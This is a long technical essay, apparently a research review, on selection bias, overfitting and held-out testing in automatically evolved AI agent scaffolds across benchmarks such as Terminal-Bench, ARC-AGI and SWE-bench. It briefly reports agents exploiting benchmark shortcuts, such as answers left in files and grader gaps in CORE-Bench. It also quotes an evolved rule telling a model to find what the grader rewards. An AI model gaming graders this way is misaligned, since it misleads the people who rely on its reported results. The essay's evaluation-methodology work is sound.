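Suppose a team builds 20 scaffolds that are all equally good. Each would solve 70% of an endless supply of tasks. The team runs each scaffold once on 89 tasks, the number in Wang and colleagues' command-line experiments, and reports the best score. If we treat the 20 runs as independent, we can estimate the winner's score as follows:

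1. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/89), or 4.9 points.
2. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The winner's expected score is therefore 70 + 1.87 × 4.9, or about 79%.

The winner looks 9 points better than it is, and no one has cheated or written a single benchmark-specific line.

All 20 scaffolds face the same 89 tasks rather than separate random samples, so the runs are not independent. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score without affecting which scaffold wins. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) makes the general point that positive correlation between candidates cancels out in the score differences that determine which one is selected.

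To allow for this, we can split the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, into a part due to differences in difficulty between tasks and a part due to variation between runs on the same task. For a task with a chance of success p, the run-to-run part is p(1 − p). Its average across tasks would be zero if each task were either always or never solved, and 0.21 if every task had a 70% chance. Suppose the average is 0.10. If only run-to-run noise separates the scaffolds, the standard deviation of a scaffold's score is √(0.10/89), or 3.4 points, and the winner looks about 6 points better than it is.

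| Equal scaffolds compared | Expected excess of the best score, independent runs | Expected excess, run-to-run noise only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 5.6 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 9.1 points | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 12.2 points | 8.4 points |

The last column assumes that all the scaffolds have the same chance of success on each task. If different scaffolds suit different tasks, the winner will also tend to be one that happens to suit these 89 tasks, and the excess will fall between the values in the two columns. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks can show whether its runs were lucky, but only new tasks can show whether it happened to suit the original ones. More data reduces the excess in either case. The 6.3 points shrink to 2.8 with five runs per task, and to 2.6 with 500 tasks and one run each.

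In practice, candidates are rarely equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected real share as s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and e is the standard deviation of the noise that differs between them. If both are 3.4 points, then on average the best of 20 candidates leads the mean by about 9 points, and half of that lead is real.

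Many automatic searches test a change and keep it if the score goes up. Noise can make them keep a harmful change even when they test only one candidate at a time. If a change lowers the true score by 3 points and the comparison has a standard error of 3 points, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages 1.6 points, although the system has become 3 points worse.

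Hu and Tang measured the effect by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification tasks and school maths. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small selection set of questions, which stayed the same every round. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction after up to 20 rounds scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one 16-question setting, where the task was to sort messages from bank customers, the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

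Validation scores also overstated the gains from GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts. On the banking task, with 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation score implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the held-out gain was only 1.2. GEPA's developers report their published results on separate test sets, so this gap does not discredit those results. Noise can also lead a search to a worse result. On a question-sorting task, one model's loop raised its held-out score by 24 points with 256 selection questions, but by 14 points with 16 questions. GEPA's held-out gains, however, did not grow with the size of the validation set. These experiments used single-answer tasks, and agents that vary more from run to run would probably show a larger effect.

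Picking the best-scoring solution from many can overfit a proxy test even without repeated rewriting. In a genomics experiment, *The Little Scientist* (2026) selected the solution with the highest proxy score from a pool of solutions, each written by a model in one shot. As the pool grew, the selected solution did worse on the full benchmark, because a larger pool was more likely to contain one faulty solution that scored highest on the proxy. A second pool with no such solution showed no decline.

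### How different should the held-out tasks be?

New tasks reveal overfitting only if they differ in the right way from the tasks used in development. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set must differ from the development set. It divides benchmarks into four levels of generality and checks 17 agent benchmarks for an appropriate held-out set. A benchmark passed if it had a held-out set at the right level or if its developers had said they intended to make one.

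| Level | Example of what the agent should do | What to hold out | Benchmarks with an appropriate held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Solve US school maths problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Book a flight, even after the website changes | Examples that differ from those in development | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Do any task on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
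| General-purpose | Browse the web and control a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed this lenient test, and seven had neither a held-out set nor any sign of a plan for one. The counts are from 2024, but the levels of generality are still useful for interpreting a claim. In many cases, Kapoor and colleagues had to guess which level a benchmark's developers intended. WebArena, for example, could be task-specific or domain-general. It would need altered copies of its websites to support a task-specific claim and new kinds of web task to support a domain-general one, and it had neither.

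"AI Agents That Matter" makes benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing a benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than inspecting every agent for them. It also recommends keeping the held-out tasks secret.

### A small gap with several explanations

The difference between a public and a private score may not directly measure overfitting. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) gives an unusually open example. Land's system for ARC-AGI-2 collects up to 29 candidate answers from three companies' models, which work from text, images or code. Three judges then read all the candidates and choose two answers to submit. Land tuned the mix of candidates and the judges' settings on the 120 public evaluation tasks. The system scored 76.1% on those tasks when Land tested it, and 72.9% on 120 semi-private tasks when ARC Prize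 tested it.

Land takes the gap of about 3 points as a sign of limited overfitting, but he also gives two other reasons for the gap. ARC Prize ran the semi-private test in a privacy mode that disabled tool calls, so models that normally wrote, ran and corrected their code had to produce it in one go. OpenAI's service was also unstable at the time, and many requests failed.

Chance could also explain the gap. With 120 tasks on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −8 to +14. The system could have lost nothing to overfitting, or more than the observed 3 points. It still scored 18.7 points above the next-best entry, GPT-5.2 Pro, on the semi-private set, at about two and a half times the cost per task.

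Land's system also scored 94.5% on semi-private tasks from the first ARC benchmark, which he had not used in its design. This is good evidence that he had not fitted it to particular ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It is weaker evidence against domain-specific overfitting, because both benchmarks use the same kind of grid. Land tested nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that a poor choice could reduce performance by around 10%. Knowing which format works helps on both ARC benchmarks, but not on a task like booking flights on a website.

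### Shortcuts in a nearly solved benchmark

Some flaws in a benchmark appear only when agents are good enough to exploit them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard after one agent had nearly solved it. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent receives the code and data behind a research paper and must reproduce a result. With the help of a language model, the team searched the agents' logs for correct answers that the grader had rejected, successes in which the agent had not properly reproduced the result, and answers that were already in a file.

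They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Earlier agents had not got far enough to hit many of these problems. The team removed or repaired the affected tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agents still scored between 97% and 100%, so they evidently didn't depend on the shortcuts.

The team also assembled 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, to see whether high scores carried over to other fields. Twelve agents solved between 84% and 100% of them. All 12 ran in Codex, a general coding scaffold, so the result doesn't show whether a scaffold tuned to CORE-Bench would transfer as well. The sample is also small, so a score of 16 out of 19 has a 95% interval from 62% to 95%. The team found the last five tasks it removed by checking tasks that Codex agents had failed, and removing tasks chosen this way tends to raise the scores. Nadgir and colleagues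 plan further corrections, since a log search finds only the kinds of problem someone thought to look for.

### What each test can detect

A random split divides one benchmark's tasks by chance into a search set and a held-out set. It detects memorised answers and lucky selection well, but it misses benchmark artifacts, which are regularities in how people built the tasks that reveal answers, because both sets contain them. CORE-Bench Hard had shortcuts in 20 of its 45 tasks. If a team had used 15 random tasks for development and 30 for testing, about 13 of the test tasks would have had a shortcut. A scaffold that told the agent to look for saved results before running any code could have raised scores on both sets. The repeated answer option in the maths benchmark LiveMath, which a later section covers, is another artifact.

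A split by task type is stricter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separating whole environments and, ideally, testing on different websites and types of task. On WebArena, a developer could work with five of the sites and test on the sixth. STeP's Reddit routines would not help on GitLab. But the six sites share a grader, a task format and a team of designers, and a scaffold could exploit any of these.

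Newly written tasks guard against leaks because neither the developers nor the model can have seen them. This matters even when developers are careful, since the model may recognise older data. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), AI agents designing models to monitor the condition of machines recognised most of the datasets from their documentation alone. However, new tasks may repeat the artifacts of the original ones if the same people write them in the same way.

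Testing the scaffold on a second benchmark changes the authors, format and grader all at once. If the scaffold still improves scores, the gain is hard to attribute to quirks of the first benchmark. The result is harder to interpret if the gain disappears, because the second benchmark may test a different skill.

Testing the scaffold with another model shows whether the two work well together, which is a separate issue from benchmark overfitting. On the corrected CORE-Bench, the scaffold CORE-Agent reached 100% with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 51% with GPT-5.4, which scored 95% in Codex. The tasks were the same, so the 51% score reflects a poor match between scaffold and model. Success with a second model can't rule out benchmark overfitting, because a scaffold with stored answers would help almost any model.

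| Test of the finished scaffold | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same tasks | Lucky runs | Everything fitted to those tasks |
| Random split | Stored answers, lucky selection | Artifacts and strategies that work across the benchmark |
| Split by task type or website | Routines for one type or site | Artifacts of the shared format or grader |
| Newly written tasks | Leaked or memorised tasks | Artifacts that the authors repeat |
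| Another benchmark | Strategies and artifacts specific to the first benchmark | Strategies that fit both benchmarks but not the intended use |
| Another model | Dependence on one model's habits | Stored answers and other benchmark overfitting |

Each of these tests must be run on the baseline as well as the new scaffold. ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder than its public ones, so almost any system will score lower on them, overfitted or not. If a baseline falls from 40% to 30% on the new tasks and the new scaffold falls from 60% to 50%, the new scaffold still leads by 20 points, whereas overfitting would reduce that lead.

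### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set stays independent only while nobody uses its results to make choices. If a team scores five finished versions on 89 held-out tasks and publishes the best, the table of equal scaffolds applies again, and the published score is about 4 points too high on average even if the versions differ only by run-to-run noise. If the team then studies the failures and fixes the scaffold, it also builds in knowledge of particular tasks. A public leaderboard can have the same effect even if no single team does this, because the top entry among 100 equally good ones is there by luck.

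One remedy is to set aside a small group of questions until the end. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions they had not used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Telling apart gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for choosing among several finished candidates without reporting a score inflated by picking a lucky one. A team stops the search, fixes a shortlist and takes a pool of tasks that the search never used. It then splits the pool many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other part scores the weighted choice. The average score across the splits estimates how well the selection rule would perform on new tasks.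 The statistical guarantee covers only that shortlist, so a team that builds new candidates after seeing the results needs another pool.

ARC Prize limits this problem by restricting access to its games. It uses 55 semi-private games to test models through the companies' online services, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves another 55 for its competition and shares them with very few partners.

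### Is it wrong to fit a scaffold to one domain?

Many developers would reply that they build a scaffold for a particular job and don't care whether it works elsewhere. A bank that wants an agent for its own forms has no reason to penalise it for failing at puzzle games. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* defends specialised designs by arguing that building a model for each machine is not overfitting, because overfitting means tuning a model to the same data used to judge it.

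The critics of benchmark-specific scaffolds largely accept this. *AI Agents That Matter* grants that STeP's design suits its developers' purpose of combining routines for tasks known in advance, but objects to using STeP's leaderboard score to judge how well web agents work in general. ARC Prize runs a second, unverified leaderboard for specialised scaffolds because it considers them economically valuable, and it expects their most general ideas to be built into commercial models eventually. It points out that prompting for step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

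A scaffold built for one domain can be a good product but poor evidence of general ability. Its developers need to test it on new tasks from that domain, including some created after the design was finished, because websites and forms change. A bank's agent might succeed on forms from last month that were held out of development, then fail when the bank moves a field. For a customer who needs only that job done, this failure matters much more than a low score on another benchmark.

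## Do automatically improved scaffolds beat repeated sampling and carry over to new tasks?

Engineers who tune a scaffold by hand read failed runs, guess at the cause and change a prompt or a tool. In 2026, many research groups gave this work to a language model that rewrites the scaffold over several rounds, a method called scaffold evolution. Each round runs the model again on every task, so the search uses compute that could have gone to repeated sampling. The search also compares several versions of the scaffold on the same few tasks, so the version it selects may be overfitted to those tasks or may have scored well by luck.

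### How the loop works

Wang and colleagues ran a loop taken from Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), an earlier method for coding agents. It works as follows:

1. The search starts from a minimal scaffold whose only tool runs shell commands.
2. The model attempts every task in the search set, and the system records each message, command and result. If the tasks come with tests, the record also shows which attempts passed.
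3. A debugger, which is the same model with other instructions, looks for the cause of each failure and the pattern behind each success. It writes a report on every task and an overview of the whole set.
4. A designer, again the same model, reads the reports and edits the scaffold. It can change the prompt, the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware, which is code that runs between the model's calls.
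5. The model attempts all the tasks again with the edited scaffold, and the cycle repeats.
6. At the end, the search keeps the version that passed the most tests. Without tests, it keeps the latest version.

AHE normally includes another agent that looks for scaffolds other people have already tuned for the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched that agent off because it would have imported solutions fitted to the test tasks.

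The designer's edits were mostly sensible. The designer usually began by adding rules to the prompt, such as producing an output early and copying fragile files before changing them. When these rules stopped helping, it added middleware, such as a check that stops the agent from finishing while a required file is missing.

### Five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues gave each of four methods five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks. In repeated sampling, the model ran the initial scaffold five times, judged its own attempts and picked one. In sequential refinement, the model read a summary of the previous attempt before starting the next. Scaffold evolution used one scaffold for all tasks and rewrote it between rounds. The fourth method rewrote the scaffold separately for each task between attempts. The table shows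 the scores without tests.

| Method, no tests available | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scaffold, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Repeated sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| Scaffold evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Rewriting for each task | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

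Evolution scored 0.8 points below the scaffold it started from and about 5 points below repeated sampling. Each score is an average over two runs. If we assume a within-task variance of 0.10, as in the last section, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 2 points. Sampling's lead over evolution is therefore probably real, but evolution's 0.8-point loss could be noise. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten attempts with Opus 4.6, evolution still scored lower than sampling, at 71.9 against 73.6.

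The comparison matched the number of attempts but left out the cost of editing the scaffold. Including that cost would make evolution look worse, so the omission doesn't weaken the negative result.

With tests available, the averages look far more lopsided.

| Method, tests available | Average pass@1 | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial scaffold, one attempt | 67.6 | – |
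| Repeated sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Rewriting for each task | 75.5 | 85.6 |

The gap between 82.0 and 69.7 makes evolution look weaker than it is. Repeated sampling uses the tests to pick the best of the five attempts at each task, which is why both columns show 82.0. Evolution uses the tests to guide the edits and to choose one scaffold for the whole benchmark, but not to pick the best attempt at each task.

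In the last column, where both methods get five attempts, evolution trails repeated sampling by only 3 points on average. The whole gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, with which evolution trailed by 9.5 points. It trailed by 1.6 with Opus 4.6 and led by 2.2 with GPT-5.4. Each model designed its own scaffold, so GPT-5.4 mini's result may reflect poor scaffold design. Still, rewriting the scaffold between attempts did not clearly solve more tasks than repeating the attempts with the old one. Showing the model its previous attempt and that attempt's test result did better, at 87.1.

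Wang and colleagues think that most edits recorded a particular fix. For a task that required counting the tokens in a dataset, the designer wrote the dataset's columns and the correct tokenizer settings into the prompt. This example comes from the method that rewrites the scaffold for each task, where such notes are legitimate. But a competent agent could often find the same facts within one attempt, so storing them saves time on tasks it could already solve. The hardest tasks stayed unsolved, and the prompt kept growing.

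### How much can 34 held-out tasks exclude?

Wang and colleagues tested whether an evolved scaffold helps on new tasks by splitting the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting scaffolds and 34 for the final test. On the 34 test tasks, the average score was 63.2 both before and after evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

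The data can't support their reading of this as a sign of severe overfitting. With two runs on each of 34 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.10, each score has a variance of 0.10/68. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √(2 × 0.10/68), or about 5 points per model. For Opus, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +12 points. Averaging over the three models narrows it to about 6 points either way. A general gain of 10 points is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a gain of 4. The interval for tasks outside these 34 would be wider, because a scaffold may help on some tasks and hurt on others.

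Choosing a scaffold by its score on 10 tasks is also close to choosing at random. On the same assumption, run-to-run noise alone gives a score from one run on 10 tasks a standard error of 10 points. The search may have produced a better scaffold that was not chosen.

Overfitting also requires a gain on the search tasks that could disappear on new ones. When Wang and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, evolution raised the average single-attempt score by only 2.1 points, and a fall from 2.1 to zero is well within the noise. The simpler reading is that the search found little of value on this benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the models already solved most tasks and because a shell with a short prompt may be nearly all the scaffold these tasks need.

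### Rewriting the scaffold during a game

The same paper has a clearly positive result on tasks chosen to leave more room for improvement. Wang and colleagues let the agent rewrite its scaffold while it played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. They started from VISTA, an existing scaffold for visual games that lets the model inspect exact pixels and keep one file of notes about the whole game and another about the current level. In the most flexible version, the agent could also write its own tools, instructions and hooks (rules that run when a certain event occurs).

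| Scaffold | What the agent can change | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus) or Codex (Terra) | Nothing | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without notes | Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA | Notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, fully editable | Notes, instructions, tools, hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Both models' scores rise by about 80% from the second row to the last. The fully editable version did better on 19 games and worse on four with Opus, and better on 18 and worse on six with Terra. If rewriting made no difference, splits this uneven would occur less than 3% of the time for either model. The overall gain is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though results on single games vary a lot.

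The game tr87 shows how a tool can help. The player has to match small symbols, and Terra misjudged their size when it looked at the picture. When it could edit only notes, it tried combinations one after another and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. In the fully editable version, it used its first turn to write a tool that extracted each symbol exactly. It later wrote another that compared symbols after rotating and reflecting them, and it won the game in 256 actions. On lp85, a puzzle about rotating rings of tiles, Opus won in both versions, but writing a search program cut its actions from 271 to 104. People took 388.

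### What did the game experiments match?

Each version could take up to 2,000 actions per game, but the design did not equalize token use. The scoring also encourages an agent to replace actions with computation. An agent's score for a level is the human number of actions divided by the agent's, squared, up to a small cap, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. There is no penalty for thinking or running a self-written tool. Opus read, wrote or ran parts of its scaffold 169 times per game in the fully editable version, compared with 24 times when it could only keep notes. This is a good trade when saving actions matters more than saving tokens, as it might for a robot, but it may not be for a customer who pays by the token.

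The baseline in the second row is also weak because VISTA clears the model's context during long sessions, and without the notes the agent has no written record to return to. Giving the notes back accounts for about 16 of Opus's 34 points. The other 18 come with the ability to write instructions, tools and hooks, which also lets the model run programs on the game's images. Testing a fixed scaffold with an ordinary Python interpreter would show whether the agent gains from rewriting its scaffold or just from being able to run code. Plain Claude Code, which is made for writing and running programs, scored only 44.3 with Opus. That counts against the idea that running code is enough, but Claude Code lacked VISTA's tools for reading exact pixels.

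VISTA's developers could study the public games, and they report perfect scores on all 25 with a newer model, Opus 5. Both the baseline and the editable versions use VISTA's interface, so any tuning of the interface to these games doesn't by itself explain the difference between them. But an interface that suits these games may make self-written tools unusually effective, and the private games have different rules. The result is evidence about the 25 public games and a reason to try the same comparison on the private ones.

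Wang and colleagues also tried five games from EdgeBench, where the agent writes a program that plays a complex game such as NetHack or a theme-park simulator. The baselines were Claude Code and Codex, which improved their programs in response to scores. Scaffold rewriting and the baselines each had 12 hours, and time spent editing the scaffold counted against the limit. Rewriting the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. It helped in seven of the ten combinations of game and model, which could easily be chance. This comparison is stricter than the one on ARC-AGI-3, and the gain is much smaller.

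### Is learning during a task a new capability?

Wang and colleagues didn't carry tools from one ARC-AGI-3 game to another, so their experiment on 25 games tested a procedure for adapting a scaffold, and each scaffold it produces is useful for one game. Fitting a scaffold to its game isn't overfitting, because the task is to learn that game.

The model wrote the tools without help from a stronger model, so its weights already contained the skill of writing them. In that sense the gain is elicitation. But the agent learned the rules of each game by playing, and stored them in notes and code. The whole system can then win a game that the same model failed to win with the same number of actions. This would meet the opening section's definition of a new capability if the advantage held at equal compute, but we don't know whether it would, because the comparison didn't match token use.

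Even within a game, much of what the agent built was narrow. On tr87, Terra wrote 17 tools, roughly one for each new layout. It also saved a written instruction noting that symbols may be rotated or reflected, which applied more widely.

### New tasks from the same benchmark

Other groups have frozen an evolved scaffold and tested it on tasks that differ to varying degrees from those used in the search. The most similar test tasks come from a random split of the same benchmark. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450. They tried to prevent overfitting by barring the designer from mentioning a task, a test file or a function from the code under repair, and by requiring every rule to make sense for a software library the designer had never seen.

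| Scaffold for GPT-5.4 | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial scaffold | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE, 20 rounds | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Restricted search, 5 rounds | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE raised scores by 9 points on the search tasks and about 3 on new ones. The restricted search raised them by 12 points on the search tasks and almost 9 on new ones. With one run per task and the usual assumption about noise, the standard error of a difference on 450 tasks is about 2 points, so a 9-point gain is unlikely to be noise. AHE's 3-point gain is also compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding of no gain on 34 tasks, because 34 tasks are too few to detect a gain that small.

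The restrictions alone brought the score to 62% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the held-out tasks. When Zhang and colleagues also asked the agent what it found hard about using the scaffold, the search score rose to 66% but the held-out score fell to 55.8%, so a team that looked only at the search tasks would have kept the worse version. A further step, which develops code and written guidance separately before merging them, gave the final 60.4%.

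All 500 tasks come from the same 12 software projects, so a random split can't detect strategies that suit only those projects. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead split SWE-Bench Pro by project, searching on tasks from one project, choosing among candidates on two others and testing on three more. Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 37.3% to 46.9%. It rose by 17 points on Ansible, which is written in Python like the project used for the search, but by only 5.5 and 2.4 points on the other two. Three projects are too few to show that the shared language caused the larger gain.

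On GAIA2, where an agent runs errands on a simulated smartphone, the success rate rose from 53.0% to 62.0% on users whose data was not used in the search. A second, independent search reached 58.6%. Most studies report one search per method, and this 3.4-point difference suggests that the result of a single search is a noisy estimate of what a method can do. The success rate fell to 50.6%, below its level before the search, when the system had neither separate tasks for choosing candidates nor reflection on earlier edits.

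### Another model

Several groups also ran their frozen scaffolds with a different model. The scaffold that Zhang and colleagues evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the 450 held-out tasks. Park and colleagues moved theirs from Opus 4.6 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 and found a gain of 5.6 points on GAIA2. Both scaffolds improved the new model's score, but by less than they had improved the original model's.

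*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its scaffold stores past runs and retrieves similar cases to adapt to each new task. It improved all six other models tested on Terminal-Bench, by about 10 points on average. But the held-out split has only 18 tasks, so each task counts for 5.6 points. The original model's rise from 72.2% to 80.6% amounts to one and a half tasks.

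### Another benchmark

In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested them on two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They did this for three models, each in a simple scaffold and in its developer's own. All 12 comparisons showed a gain, ranging from 1.1 to 7.9 points and averaging about 3.5. Most of the gains would be inconclusive alone, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 12 comparisons.

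The method compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task to derive a piece of advice and a condition for giving it. For example, when the agent is about to submit its work, the advice might be to check it against the task's requirements. The method discards advice that would appear in nearly every run or that depends on the solution to the original task.

Xia and colleagues also explain why good agents are hard to improve. Let p be the original success rate, r the share of failures that the new scaffold fixes, and q the share of successes that it breaks. The change in the success rate is

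(1 − p)r − pq.

Suppose a new scaffold fixes 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. An agent that starts at 40% gains 18 points and loses 4. An agent that starts at 80% gains 6 and loses 8, so the same scaffold makes it worse.

On DeepSWE, where one model started at 73.2%, Xia and colleagues compared their scaffold with one from Meta-Harness, another search method. Each scaffold fixed failures worth about 13 points. Xia and colleagues' scaffold also broke successes worth 9.7 points, for a net gain of 3.2, while the Meta-Harness scaffold broke successes worth 16.8 points, for a net loss of 4.1. Some of these changes are noise. At a within-task variance of 0.10, rerunning the original scaffold would appear to fix failures worth about 10 points and break as many successes. The new advice in Xia and colleagues' scaffold may therefore have done almost no damage.

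In Park and colleagues' tests, Meta-Harness also slightly lowered the score on SWE-Bench Pro and left the GAIA2 score almost unchanged. Both groups were testing a competitor's method, so they had less reason to tune it well.

The size of the search set also mattered. Xia and colleagues' scaffold lowered the DeepSWE score by 2 to 3 points when the search used 25 or 50 source tasks, but raised it by 1.2 points with 75 tasks and by 3.2 points with 100.

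### Other kinds of task

A small experiment in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of gains shrinking as tasks become less like those used to improve the scaffold. Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving the scaffold around LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. The search for improvements used three tasks about making computer systems faster, graded from 0 to 1.

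| Where they tested the frozen scaffold | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three search tasks | +0.12 |
| Other tasks of the same kind, same model | +0.06 |
| Tasks of the same kind, GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated kinds of task | No clear gain |

The final scaffold told the model to find out what the grader rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore the best version before finishing. This advice mentions no specific task, yet it did not clearly help with unrelated work such as training models. The first rule is also useful mainly when a program grades the result. Part of LongCat's gain may come from the ability of Opus 4.8, the stronger model that wrote the advice.

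Huang and colleagues developed three scaffolds, each on a different benchmark, and tested them on six other benchmarks, including law questions, general knowledge and software repair. Of the 18 scores, eight rose, nine stayed the same and one fell. The largest gain was from 81.8% to 87.9% on MMMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the next largest was from 70.6% to 76.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. These scores match 27 and 29 questions out of 33 on MMMLU, and 12 and 13 tasks out of 17 on SWE-Bench Pro, so the gains may amount to one or two extra answers.

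### Storing lessons in notes or in weights

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared two places where a system can keep what it learns. The puzzles came from the first ARC benchmark, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each system received eight new versions of each of 25 puzzles, in a mixed order. It could submit answers or ask for worked examples. Each wrong answer and each example added one unit to its penalty, and failing a puzzle added 16.

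They then froze the system and tested it on 100 fresh versions of the known puzzles and 100 new puzzles. The table shows how much of its costs each system saved compared with the same system with its memory wiped. Brackets give 95% intervals. GLM-5.3 Flash is the stronger of the two models.

| System | Saved on known puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, keeps its own notes and tools | 12% (−3 to 27) | 0% (−11 to 10) |
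| The same, told to save and reuse a program for each puzzle | 74% (64 to 84) | 7% (−2 to 16) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, fixed routine that stores programs | 81% (59 to 100) | 5% (−6 to 14) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% (48 to 67) | 29% (23 to 35) |

Stored programs helped a great deal on repeated puzzles but had no measurable effect on new ones, as we would expect, because a program for one rule doesn't solve another. The intervals are still consistent with a modest saving of up to about 15% on new puzzles. Changing Qwen's weights produced a clear gain on new puzzles.

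The comparison doesn't show that weights are always the better place to store lessons. Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model that was reading expert instructions, so some of Qwen's gain came from GLM's ability. Two methods of training without that teacher failed. The benchmark's penalty also covers only wrong answers and examples, not the computation used for training. But when Lenton and colleagues had GLM write notes for Qwen, the notes reduced the penalty on new puzzles little or not at all, so a good teacher was not enough when the lessons had to go through notes.

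### Did the transfer studies match compute?

The main transfer comparisons usually test the frozen scaffold against the original scaffold or one produced by another search. None tests it against repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

| Study | Farthest test of the frozen scaffold | What the comparison held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | New tasks, same benchmark | Attempts per task |
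| Zhang and colleagues | New tasks and another model | Attempts per task |
| Park and colleagues | Other software projects or users, and another model | Attempts per task |
| Xia and colleagues | Other benchmarks | Execution limits |
| Li and colleagues | Unrelated kinds of task | Time limit for each task |
| Huang and colleagues | Six other benchmarks | Neither tokens nor money |
| Lenton and colleagues | New puzzles | Prices of wrong answers and examples |

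Scaffolds given the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of compute. The edits in AutoSaddler may raise the number of steps an agent can take, and a scaffold that runs tests and repairs its own work will often use more tokens per attempt. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold of Huang and colleagues beat Codex, the best baseline, but used 72% more input tokens. It still cost a third less because the provider charged a lower rate for repeated text. That comparison leaves out the cost of the search, and the number of tasks was small.

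Zhang and colleagues' gain of almost 9 points is the most likely to exceed what repeated sampling could achieve. On Terminal-Bench, letting the model make five attempts and choose one added about 4 points. But that figure comes from a different benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which may have left more room for a scaffold to help. Running their initial scaffold several times on the same 450 tasks would show whether sampling can match the gain.

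An evolved scaffold can be useful even if one attempt with it only matches the score from five attempts with the old scaffold. If an attempt costs about the same with either scaffold, the price per task would fall by about 80%, and the savings would cover the cost of the search after the break-even number of tasks worked out earlier.

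## Can one gain be divided into overfitting, extra compute and real improvement?

The studies in the last section usually tested for either overfitting or the effect of extra compute. Ding and colleagues tried to measure both in a single gain. Their method, Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), takes a scaffold that an automatic search has improved and divides its gain on the search set into three parts.

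### Four versions of one scaffold

The method needs four scores, all with the same model on the same tasks:

- A: the initial scaffold
- B: the initial scaffold with as much inference compute as the evolved one uses
- C: the evolved scaffold with any detected shortcuts disabled
- D: the evolved scaffold as the search left it

The three parts are

T = B − A, O = D − C, and G = C − B.

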